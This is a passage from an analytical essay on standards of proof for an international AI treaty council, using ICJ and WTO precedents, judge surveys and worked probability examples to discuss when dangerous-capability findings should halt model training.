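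In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* case, Japan first argued that the judges could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, quoting the 2008 hormones ruling almost word for word. The judges used their own version, examining whether the whaling programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". They did not judge whether those objectives were worth pursuing or whether Japan had chosen the best method.

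Japan's catches did most damage to its case.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season and 103 in 2012–13, with an average of about 450 a year |
| Fin whale | 50, after two trial seasons at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons, 10 of them in the first |
| Humpback whale | 50, after two trial seasons at zero | None |

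Japan's previous programme had aimed for about 400 minke whales a year. Japan justified raising the target to 850 by saying it now wanted to model competition among several whale species. Yet it caught no humpbacks and hardly any fin whales, and it never revised its aims or targets. Japan attributed the shortfall to a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by activists, but the minke catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the sabotage it described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still give useful results, which weakened its case for 850.

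The targets themselves also looked doubtful. Japan stated in its own plan that researchers would need at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect one of the changes they were looking for, but it set the target at 50 of each. For minke whales, the number depended heavily on choices the plan barely explained. To detect a particular fall in the pregnancy rate, researchers would need 663 whales a year over six years but only 87 a year over twelve. Japan chose six years for minkes and twelve for the other species, although it wanted to study them together.

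By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme. It could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's objectives. A senior Japanese fisheries official had also told a parliamentary committee that the programme was needed for a stable supply of minke meat. The Court found by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research (International Court of Justice (2014)).

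The judges reached this result by comparing Japan's conduct with its own plan, without settling any difficult point of biology. Scientists for both sides were cross-examined, unlike those in *Pulp Mills*, and they agreed that Japan had not clearly explained its sample sizes. An AI council could use the same method on a developer that claimed an exemption for safety research. If the developer said it needed a huge training run to study deception but then ran hardly any tests for deception, the council could reject the claim without knowing much about neural networks.

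### Misreading experts and trusting them too much

Close review is risky because judges may misunderstand a statistic, as in the hormones footnote, or prefer the expert who speaks most clearly. They may also present a political choice as a scientific one, which is a greater risk on a council of governments than in a court. If council members could decide for themselves what a model can do, each government would have a reason to find its own company's model harmless and its rival's dangerous.

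Judge Hisashi Owada, who dissented in the whaling case, argued for more restraint. He would have asked whether the programme was based on coherent reasoning and had the support of respected whale scientists, even if they were in a minority. Japan might have won under that test, since its own expert thought the programme had already produced valuable information.

Loose review can let biased findings stand, because the experts may depend on the people they assess or on the governments that appointed them. The whaling commission's own Scientific Committee had disagreed about Japan's programme for years without stopping it. Nick Gales, a scientist who testified for Australia, said that committee members often dismissed criticism as politically motivated, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides (Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*). Gales was hardly neutral, but his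 account is plausible. An AI panel might be just as reluctant if its members hoped for jobs at the companies they assessed, while members who had campaigned for a halt could bias it against those companies.

The four-step test only partly protects against a captured panel. The second step excludes cranks, but a well-credentialed scientist with a conflict of interest would pass. The third step is more useful, since a biased report often contains a gap in reasoning that an outsider can find. A treaty should therefore address capture mainly through its appointment rules, by requiring members to disclose their financial interests and having several governments choose them.

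It also matters whose assessment judges defer to. In the hormones case, deference would have helped a government that wanted to restrict hormone-treated beef, while in the whaling case it would have helped one that wanted to continue whaling. If an AI council reviewed a developer's safety assessment under the four-step test, training could continue based on a respectable minority view that the model was safe. The council should defer to the treaty's own panel and treat the developer's assessment as evidence for that panel to weigh.

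### Reviewing a panel's report on a model

Suppose a panel reports, by four votes to three, that a model can disable a power grid without human help. The model got into nine of twelve simulated grids. The majority thinks real grids have similar defences, while the minority thinks human operators would notice the attack and stop it. The council could apply the four steps as follows.

A review of the finding would begin by identifying the evidence behind it, including the exact version of the model, the logs and the design of the simulations. If the report relied mostly on general studies of AI and hacking, it would fail at once, as the European studies did in 1998.

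The council would then check who built the simulations and ran the tests, whether they were qualified, and whether specialists would regard the method as sound. It would not need to ask whether most specialists would have chosen it.

The council would next examine the reasoning. The nine successes support a conclusion about simulated grids, so the majority must give evidence that real grids are similar. The majority must also answer the minority's point about human operators. If it wrote only that "in our judgement" operators would be too slow, the council should return the report, just as the trade judges required Australia to explain its experts' estimates. The diplomats can use the minority's opinion to identify which parts of the majority's reasoning to check.

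Finally, the council would ask whether the finding justifies the proposed measure. A well-supported finding about power grids might justify stopping further training of that model, but it would not by itself justify stopping the developer's work on a small translation model.

The split creates a difficulty that trade panels seldom face, because both opinions might pass all four steps, just as Cogliano regarded each side's view of a safe dose as an assumption. Under WTO rules, the importing government may follow whichever respectable view it prefers. If an AI council had the same freedom, governments would choose the opinion that suited their own companies. The treaty should make the majority's finding the panel's finding and let the council set it aside only for failing a named step.

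If three members found the ability and four disagreed, a copy of the WTO rule would let the council halt training on the minority's view. Some drafters might want that for catastrophic risks, but they should state it openly in the treaty. A more modest rule would let a minority of three require a second round of tests, run by people who had not worked on the first.

Even a unanimous report could pass all four steps with a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right, because the test shows only that the conclusion is defensible. The WTO's judges could accept this because governments may restrict food on a mere possibility of harm. If an AI treaty requires a higher standard of proof for a halt, the panel must apply that standard itself and report how confident it is. The council would then review the reasons for that confidence along with the rest of the report.

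## What do the standards mean as probabilities?

Judges who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt usually choose about 90%. International courts avoid such numbers, for some good reasons. But an AI council would receive much of its evidence as test scores and error rates, so it would need to know how much certainty those can provide.

### What judges answered

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports the largest recent set of answers.

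The 2016 article covers 124 American trial judges, nearly all from state courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between December 2007 and April 2012. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely their answers spread around the average.

| Standard in American law | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion, for a brief police stop | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
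| Probable cause, for an arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), for most civil claims | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence, for ending parental rights, for example | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, for a criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

The judges were those who attended the conferences, not a random sample, but older surveys gave similar results for the criminal standard. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed federal judges in 1981 and got an average of about 90%. Of the 171 who gave a figure, 21 wrote 100%, which taken literally would make almost any conviction impossible. McCauliff also reprints a survey of ten New York judges, nine of whom put the criminal standard between 76% and 95%, so evidence that made guilt 85% likely would have been enough for some of them but not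 for others.

Judges disagree most about the lowest standards. The federal judges McCauliff surveyed put probable cause anywhere from 10% to 90%. This is a problem for a treaty that uses "reasonable grounds to believe", the usual test for UN inquiries, because that test most closely resembles probable cause.

Judges may also apply a different standard from the one they state. In *The civil standard of proof*, Schweizer (2013) asked 160 Swiss judges and judicial clerks how convinced a Swiss court must be in a civil case. The median answer was 91%. They and a comparison group from the German public also decided an invented dispute over a loan of 20,000 francs. In Schweizer's analysis of both groups, the lender had an even chance of winning once the person deciding was about 63% convinced.

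At least one American court has relied on such a survey. In a 2004 robbery case in Washington, DC, the only evidence against a teenager came from a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. Two of the three appeal judges reversed the finding of guilt, partly because an earlier survey suggested that few judges would convict at 80%. The third called the search for a number "fool's gold". The majority's comparison was also questionable, since a witness's confidence isn't the probability that the accused is guilty. An AI council could make the same mistake by treating a model's 80% score on a set of hacking tasks as an 80% chance that the model has the capability in the treaty.

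International judges rarely state even a verbal standard. Rosalyn Higgins, who had criticised the ICJ's vagueness in *Oil Platforms*, attributed this reluctance to the difference between the English-speaking and continental legal traditions when she addressed UN delegates as the court's president (*Speech by H.E. Judge Rosalyn Higgins*, 2007). The ICJ has judges from both traditions, and they can agree that a claim is proved without agreeing on a percentage. But the lack of a stated standard makes rulings unpredictable. Zavala Achurra and Salas Kantor write in *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication* that the outcome often depends on whose evidence the tribunal finds more persuasive.

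### What a threshold assumes about mistakes

A council could instead derive its threshold from the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, F the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed trigger. If the council halts training, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If it lets training continue, the expected cost is p × M. Halting is better when

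p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

F and M measure how much worse a false halt and a missed trigger are than the right decision. If a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false halt, the council should halt at any probability above 1/20, or 5%. If a false halt is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and many scholars justify the ordinary civil standard this way.

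Criminal law openly treats convicting an innocent person as a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* connects the usual figure of 90% with Blackstone's ratio.

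A council that required 95% certainty before any halt would therefore treat a false halt as 19 times worse than a missed trigger. Few supporters of a pause treaty believe that, but they could accidentally write it into the text by borrowing the criminal standard or the ICJ's rule that graver charges need stronger proof. A 5% threshold is just as demanding in the other direction, since training could continue only if testers were at least 95% confident that the capability was absent.

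Schweizer's work suggests that people can easily choose a standard that doesn't match how bad they think each kind of error is. He asked 47 Swiss judges, clerks and conciliation officials to divide an imaginary 100,000 francs between preventing the possible outcomes of a loan dispute. Most spent equal amounts on preventing the two kinds of error, and the average answers implied a threshold of 51%, far below the 91% that Swiss court members had given when asked directly.

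### From one positive test to three

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of models like the one under review have a dangerous hacking ability. A test flags 80% of the models that have the ability and 10% of those that don't. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability and 900 don't. The test flags 80 of the first group and 90 of the second, so the probability that a flagged model has the ability is 80 out of 170, or about 47%.

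A second test with the same error rates would flag 64 of those 80 models and 9 of those 90, if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table compares the results with the average answers from the American survey.

| Positive results | Flagged models with the ability | Flagged models without it | Probability of the ability | Standards it might satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 90 | 47% | Reasonable suspicion, and nearly probable cause |
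| Two | 64 | 9 | 88% | Clear and convincing evidence, and nearly beyond reasonable doubt |
| Three | About 51 | About 1 | 98% | Beyond reasonable doubt |

By the standards of international courts, one positive result might give reasonable grounds to believe, and two might be convincing evidence. Three might be fully conclusive, though an ICJ judge would want to know much more than the error rates before being fully convinced.

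After a single positive result from a fairly good test, a model is still slightly more likely to lack the ability than to have it, because models without it are so much more common. But if a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false halt, the council should stop training before any test, since the starting probability of 10% already exceeds the 5% threshold which that ratio implies. One negative result would then lower the probability to about 2%, and training could resume.

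People tend to underestimate how quickly independent evidence adds up. The Big Questions (2010), a blog, recounts an experiment by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who asked lawyers which of two urns a small sample of balls had come from. They thought the sample might raise the probability of one urn from 50% to 55%, but the correct figure was about 98%.

A second test adds much less evidence if it shares a flaw with the first. Suppose the first test's false alarms happened mostly because its answers had leaked into the training data, and the second test uses similar questions. Of the 90 models that the first test wrongly flagged, the second might flag 54 instead of 9. If it still detects 64 of the 80 capable models, the probability that a model with two positive results is capable is 64 out of 118, or 54%. If the second test repeated every result of the first, the probability would stay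 at 47%, however many times the inspectors ran it.

### Several likely facts, and many tests

A trigger finding has several parts, and each can be likely even when the whole finding is unlikely. Suppose a panel is 80% sure each that a model can break into secure networks, that further training would let it do so without human help, and that this ability would meet the treaty's definition. If the three are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the panel is only 60% sure of each, the probability falls to about 22%, so a council that asked only whether each part was more likely than not could halt training on a finding that was probably wrong.

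Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox, because courts commonly apply the standard to each element of a claim separately. *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* explains that American criminal law also requires proof of each element beyond reasonable doubt. Clermont's *Death of paradox* defends the law's approach with fuzzy logic, a system for reasoning about degrees of truth in which a combined claim is as strong as its weakest part. Fuzzy logic may describe how judges think, but a council trying to limit false halts needs to know how often the whole finding would be right. To be 95% sure of three independent parts together, it would need to be about 98% sure of each.

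The parts of a real finding are rarely fully independent. For example, a model that is very good at breaking into networks is also more likely to be able to work without help. If three parts each have a probability of 80%, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so the panel should estimate the probability of the whole finding directly as well as that of each part.

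Testing many models makes at least one false alarm more likely. If inspectors run the test from the example once on each of 50 harmless models, they should expect about five false alarms and are almost certain to get at least one. Even if they require two independent positive results before flagging a model, there is roughly a 40% chance that they will wrongly flag at least one of the 50. A newspaper that reported only the flagged model would make the evidence look much stronger than it was.

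Developers can also exploit the test by repeating it. The test misses a capable model 20% of the time, so a developer that ran five independent versions would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring result to submit. The council should therefore require testers to register each test before running it and to report every result.

### Objections to using numbers

Rival governments would disagree about F and M, partly because a false halt would harm the leading country most. Suppose one government thinks a missed trigger is 19 times as bad as a false halt, and another thinks the two are equally bad. Their thresholds for halting are 5% and 50%. One positive test puts the probability that the trigger has been met at 47%, so only the first government would halt. A second positive test raises it to 88%, and both would halt. More evidence can therefore settle some disputes about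 halting even if the governments still disagree about F and M.

Judges on the same court can disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. McCauliff describes *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence must be before a state permanently ends parents' rights over their children. The majority thought that a wrongful termination would hurt the parents more than a wrongful refusal would hurt the child, so it required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenters thought the state had balanced the interests fairly and could use the ordinary civil standard.

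The starting probability is just as contestable. If a government began at 1% instead of 10%, two independent positive tests would bring it only to 39%, while one that began at 50% would reach 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists a related difficulty, the reference class problem. The starting figure depends on which group of models the council uses for comparison, and models of the same size, from the same developer or trained by the same method could all give different figures. The panel could reduce the dispute by reporting how strongly the test results support one conclusion over the other, separately from any starting probability. In the example, a positive result is eight times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it.

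That figure of eight is hard to establish. To measure how often a test detects an ability, testers need models they already know have it. They can find or build some for ordinary hacking tasks, but not for an ability that no model has yet shown. For such an ability, the panel's error rates would be expert guesses, and stating them as numbers can make them look like measurements. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint, after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, that NASA had turned engineers' judgements into absurdly low estimates of risk.

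A standard of proof also has to produce findings that people will accept. In 1970 the US Supreme Court called the criminal standard "indispensable to command the respect and confidence of the community". A low threshold might minimise expected losses and still destroy confidence in a treaty. If a council halted ten models that each had a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine of the halts would be false, and governments might leave the treaty before the council found a dangerous model. Drafters could count that loss of trust as part of F, but it would be hard to measure.

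Legal philosophers also doubt that statistics alone can justify a finding. If 95% of models above a certain size had a dangerous ability, a council could be 95% sure that the next one had it too, without testing it. Many people would still call a finding on that basis unfair, because none of the evidence would concern that model. The statistic might justify a presumption that the developer could rebut, but a final finding should rest on tests of the model itself.

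These objections are stronger against an automatic numerical rule than against using numbers to explain a standard. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an experiment with mock juries in which changing the legal wording of the standard made no difference to verdicts, but raising a stated percentage from 51% to 71% or 91% produced more acquittals. Words alone can also mislead readers. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, yet members of the public in one study took it to mean 65% to 75%. Researchers found that people understood the panel best when it gave both the phrase and the number.

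A single percentage still leaves out the weight of the evidence. Bills describes what some scholars call resilience, or how well an estimate would withstand new information. After two positive tests in the example, the probability is 88%, but a negative result on a third would reduce it to 61%. If inspectors could finish the third test within days, the council would have good reason to wait for it before ordering a long halt. If the test would take a year, or no useful test remained, the council would have to decide based on the 88% estimate.

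## Which standard fits which step in declaring a trigger?

If more burdensome measures require stronger proof, a treaty needs a standard of proof for every step from the first suspicion to a finding that a state broke the treaty. An invented case helps show where the choice of standard changes the outcome.

### The evidence file

Suppose a treaty halts the training of any model that can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Inspectors let a model attack 20 simulated networks, and the treaty presumes that it has the ability if it gets into at least 10. An international inspectorate has collected this evidence about one large model:

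- In the inspectorate's own test, the model got into 13 of the 20 networks.
- A second team from the inspectorate built 20 different networks and tested the same version. The model got into 12.
- The developer tested that version too and reports that it got into four. It gave the model two hours for each network, while the inspectors gave it a full day.
- Nine days of computing logs, which the treaty requires the developer to keep, are missing. The developer blames a storage fault.
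- An engineer at the company says that managers ran another test during those nine days, disliked the result and had the logs deleted. The engineer has a screenshot, which nobody has authenticated.

The two positive results are the strongest evidence, because leaked answers to one set of networks would not help with the other. A suspicious government would still ask who ran the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to run tests that need deep access only on models from their own jurisdiction, so governments would have to recognise each other's results. An inspectorate with staff from several countries would partly avoid this problem.

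The engineer's account and the missing logs support each other only if the engineer learned about the gap independently. The account deserves some weight if the inspectorate had kept the dates of the gap secret and the engineer named them correctly. But if everyone in the office knew about the gap, someone with a grudge could have invented a story to fit it.

Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews to enforce their draft treaty. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it restricts. In such a small field, a company might identify the engineer even from an anonymous statement, so the inspectorate may have to withhold details that would make the account more convincing. The council should assess the account separately from the test scores, much as the International Court of Justice put witness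 statements, UN reports and Myanmar's non-cooperation under separate headings.

### Five decisions on the same evidence

The table applies a different standard to each decision. It splits the last decision in two because losing records and hiding them are very different accusations.

| Step | Standard | Who bears the burden | Is the file enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Reason to suspect that the model has the ability | Inspectorate | Yes |
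| Demand records | None for records the treaty requires; reasonable grounds to believe that any other material would help | Inspectorate, for the other material; the developer must then produce it or explain | Yes |
| Order a three-week halt | Reasonable grounds to believe that the model has the ability or soon will, plus urgency and a risk of irreparable harm | Inspectorate | Only with the training schedule and evidence of the risk |
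| Declare the trigger | Convincing evidence that the tested version has the ability | Inspectorate, although two high scores oblige the developer to answer | Not yet |
| Find that a state failed to ensure record-keeping | Balance of probabilities | The state, which must show that the developer kept the records | Yes, unless the storage fault is real and the treaty excuses it |
| Find that a state deliberately hid evidence | Fully conclusive evidence | Whoever makes the accusation | No |

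**The inquiry and the records.** One positive test is enough to open an inquiry, and the engineer's account alone might be enough if inspectors can check some of its details. The developer should hand over the required records even when it is not under suspicion, as companies do for an auditor. Training data and model weights are more sensitive, so the inspectorate should explain how they would help. Requiring it to prove the ability first would repeat the mistake in the first *Al Bashir* decision.

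Plausibility would be too weak a test for ordering the short halt. Two high scores give reasonable grounds to believe that this model has the ability. But the file doesn't show when the next stage of training begins, or what effects it could have that the council couldn't reverse. The inspectorate can demand the schedule and the security plans as records. The council should order the halt if a much larger stage would start before the inspectors finish and the developer can't show that it could contain the resulting model.

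**The trigger.** The choice between convincing evidence and the balance of probabilities could decide whether a trigger is declared. With the error rates in the earlier worked example, two positive results and one equally reliable negative result give a 61% probability that the model has the ability. That meets the balance of probabilities but is below the 73% that American judges, on average, associated with clear and convincing evidence.

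The developer's test is probably less reliable, because a model that can't break into a network in two hours might manage it in a day. If the time limit makes the test miss half of all capable models, the probability that this model is capable is 80%. The inspectors can check whether the time limit matters by repeating the developer's test with a full day for each network. If the model then gets into 12, the time limit explains the conflict, and the evidence is convincing. If it still gets into only four, the inspectors need to find out whether their own networks share an unrealistic weakness.

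Someone who thinks a missed trigger is far worse than a false halt would object to waiting for this test, since the probability already exceeds any threshold they would choose. But the short halt limits the danger while the inspectors work, and a rival government is much more likely to accept a long halt once the inspectors have resolved the conflict. If the developer blocks the new test, the argument for waiting fails, and the treaty should let the council decide on the balance of probabilities so that the developer gains nothing by obstructing. Drafters could extend that rule to cases where no useful test remains, if they are willing to accept more false halts.

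Many supporters of AI "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, would put the burden of proof on developers. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the prevailing expectation in the international debate is that developers will show, before release, that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, also want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but admit that nobody can do this yet.

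That admission is a strong reason to keep the burden of proof on the inspectorate for a long halt, because no leading developer could fully meet it. Placing the burden on the developer makes more sense for permission to release a model, since delaying a release is usually less disruptive than stopping research and the developer can keep testing in the meantime.

A well-chosen standard of proof also can't fix a vague definition of the trigger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that existing thresholds for AI are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. The invented treaty avoids much of this problem by naming a test and a score, but governments would still argue about what "well-defended" means.

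The missing logs give the council a reason to trust the evidence it has about the model, and they may also be a breach of the treaty in themselves. The Myanmar judgment is a useful precedent because the Court found, according to the IIMM, that Myanmar had violated the Court's order to preserve evidence, and this finding was separate from the finding of genocide.

Deliberate concealment is much harder to prove. The engineer blames managers, not officials, and a storage fault is still a reasonable explanation. Even a confession from the managers would not show that their government knew. Scher and colleagues' draft commits states to a dispute resolution process meant to limit unnecessary "Protective Actions". States could use that process to address this accusation separately from the trigger.

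### Lifting the halt

The short halt expires by itself, but a declared trigger does not, so the treaty needs a rule for lifting it. Earlier agreements offer little help. Lennart Finke surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties for *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

Finke proposes four criteria for a condition that would relax limits on AI:

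- **Accuracy:** it captures whether the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the limits in place.
- **Verifiability:** governments can tell without ambiguity when a developer has met it.
- **Sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about the risk still has a way out.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

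Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes a cap on computing power that applies to everyone. Finke suggests that a restriction on capability might not need a condition for relaxing it, because it would target the danger directly. That seems too optimistic for a halt on one model, since the council may have misjudged the model's ability or the developer may have learned to contain it.

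Those two possibilities need different burdens of proof. Suppose the developer discovers after the declaration that both sets of simulated networks had a software flaw that real networks lack, and the council's estimate drops from 80% to 45%. If the developer had to prove that the ability was absent, the halt would continue on evidence too weak to have justified it. Once the developer has produced serious new evidence that the finding was wrong, the inspectorate should have to prove the ability again.

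If the developer accepts the finding but says it has made the model safe, it should bear the burden of proving it. It designed the safeguards and is asking for an exception, and trade law also makes a government prove any exception it relies on. The standard should again be convincing evidence, this time that the safeguards will work.

Such evidence can be misleading. Finke describes a study in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The council should therefore lift a halt provisionally at first, and restore it if someone defeats the safeguards.

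An automatic expiry date would be simpler. Finke grades fixed time limits high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, because a developer can wait for the end date without reducing the risk. Finke grades progress in safety research and social preparedness high on accuracy but low on precedent. A review every six months, at which the developer could present its evidence, would combine some advantages of both.

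For a halt on one model, verifiability should probably rank above sovereignty. The state can still train other models, so it gives up less than under a general cap. And if rivals can't check why the council lifted the halt, they may suspect favouritism and restart their own restricted work. Scher and colleagues suggest tougher conditions for ending the much broader halt they propose, including years of success in solving problems of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). It would be unreasonable to demand that of one developer with one halted model.

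### How long would it take?

The Gambia filed its case on 11 November 2019 and got an interim order 73 days later, but waited seven years for the judgment. According to the IIMM's chronology, the Court did not reject Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction until 2022. Written arguments then continued until December 2024, with two extensions for Myanmar. The hearings began more than a year later, and the judges deliberated for almost ten months.

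Trade panels are faster. WTO rules call for a report within six months of a panel's appointment, though many panels take well over a year. UN inquiries often report within five to eighteen months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and the last column below uses that estimate.

| Procedure | Time taken | Fall in the compute needed for the same capability |
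|---|---|---|
| ICJ interim order on Myanmar | 73 days | 1.2-fold |
| UN mission on Gaza, from Goldstone's appointment in 2009 | About 5 months | 1.6-fold |
| UN commission on North Korea | 11 months | 2.7-fold |
| North American panel on Mexico's maize | 16 months | 4.3-fold |
| WTO dispute over New Zealand's apples, with appeal | 39 months | 36-fold |
| ICJ judgment on Myanmar | 7 years | About 2,200-fold |

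If that trend lasted seven years, a developer could reach the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP model with less than 10²¹ FLOP, far below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, less time than any inquiry or panel in the table took.

An AI council would have to work as quickly as a court issuing an interim order. It could give the developer a week to produce records, then take three days to decide on a three-week halt. If it could renew the halt twice, it would have nine weeks to decide on the trigger. The whole process would take 73 days, as long as The Gambia waited for temporary protection.

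That is ambitious but not absurd, because much of the ICJ's delay came from matters a treaty could settle in advance. States could accept the council's jurisdiction when they join, and the rules could limit each side to one written argument. Inspectors can also rerun a test overnight, whereas investigators in Myanmar's case spent years finding and protecting witnesses. Ruling on the charge of deliberate concealment can take a year or more, since the decision to continue the halt doesn't depend on it.

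### Objections to borrowing from courts

**Governments may reject low standards because rivals could abuse them.** Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A nine-week halt on the leading American model could use up nearly a third of that lead if Chinese developers below the threshold kept working. A rival might therefore give the inspectorate weak evidence just before an important training run. The United States would have good reason to fear this, and so would China if it took the lead.

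The best protection is to limit what can be done on weak evidence. Under the five-step procedure, a suspicion can lead only to an inquiry. Only the inspectorate can request a halt, and it would need results from its own tests, so a rival's allegation would not be enough. The treaty could also forbid a second interim halt on the same version without substantially new evidence. A badly timed three-week halt could still hurt a company, and governments that consider this unacceptable would probably not join any treaty with a capability trigger.

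**A high standard may never be met in time.** The short halt and a trigger based on present ability both reduce this danger, but faster procedure alone would not solve the problem. Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because stopping further training does not prevent people from using a model that already exists. If such a model already existed, the council would also have to restrict its use and secure its weights.

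This is another reason to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a substantial safety margin while evaluations remain imprecise, although it would use evaluations to adjust a compute threshold, not as the main trigger. It also points out that tests for known dangers can't detect unknown ones. That objection is persuasive, and the best reply is to keep a compute limit as well. A capability trigger could then catch models that become dangerous below the limit, without having to catch everything.

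**The wording may matter less than who applies it.** In the Myanmar case, the majority kept the wording of the earlier genocide judgments, but six judges rejected the result. Marko Milanovic notes at EJIL: Talk! that the dissenters included the judges who had sat on the Bosnian and Croatian cases. With a few different judges, the court could easily have reached the opposite result under the same wording. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government, which lost the case, called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" despite the demanding standard.

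This objection is largely right. A veto for the United States and China, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, would let either government protect its own company almost regardless of the standard of proof. A written standard still helps, because council members must give reasons that others can examine, but it needs a supporting voting rule. Under WTO rules, governments adopt a panel's report automatically unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. An AI treaty could similarly let the technical panel's finding take effect unless a large majority of the council identified a serious flaw in it. An appeal should not suspend the finding, because a losing government at the WTO can now block a report alone by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

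The IIMM (2026) concluded from the January hearings that independent, specialised investigators are especially important where access is limited and standards of proof are high. This conclusion partly endorses the IIMM's own work, but the judges gave its evidence considerable weight. Negotiators with limited time might do better to discuss who appoints the inspectors than the difference between "convincing" and "clear and convincing".

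**Courts judge past conduct, but a model changes during the inquiry.** The council can judge a preserved copy of the tested version, but a halt must also apply to later versions. Otherwise, the developer could escape it by training the model for another day. The treaty could require the council to presume that later versions keep an ability until the developer shows they have lost it.

A negative result, by contrast, should expire. The treaty could set the limit at three months, or sooner if the developer adds a set amount of training or gives the model powerful new tools. Even that rule could fail if methods suddenly improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A developer that makes a comparable discovery should have to report it and retest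 its models without waiting for the old results to expire, although inspectors might struggle to detect one that it kept secret.
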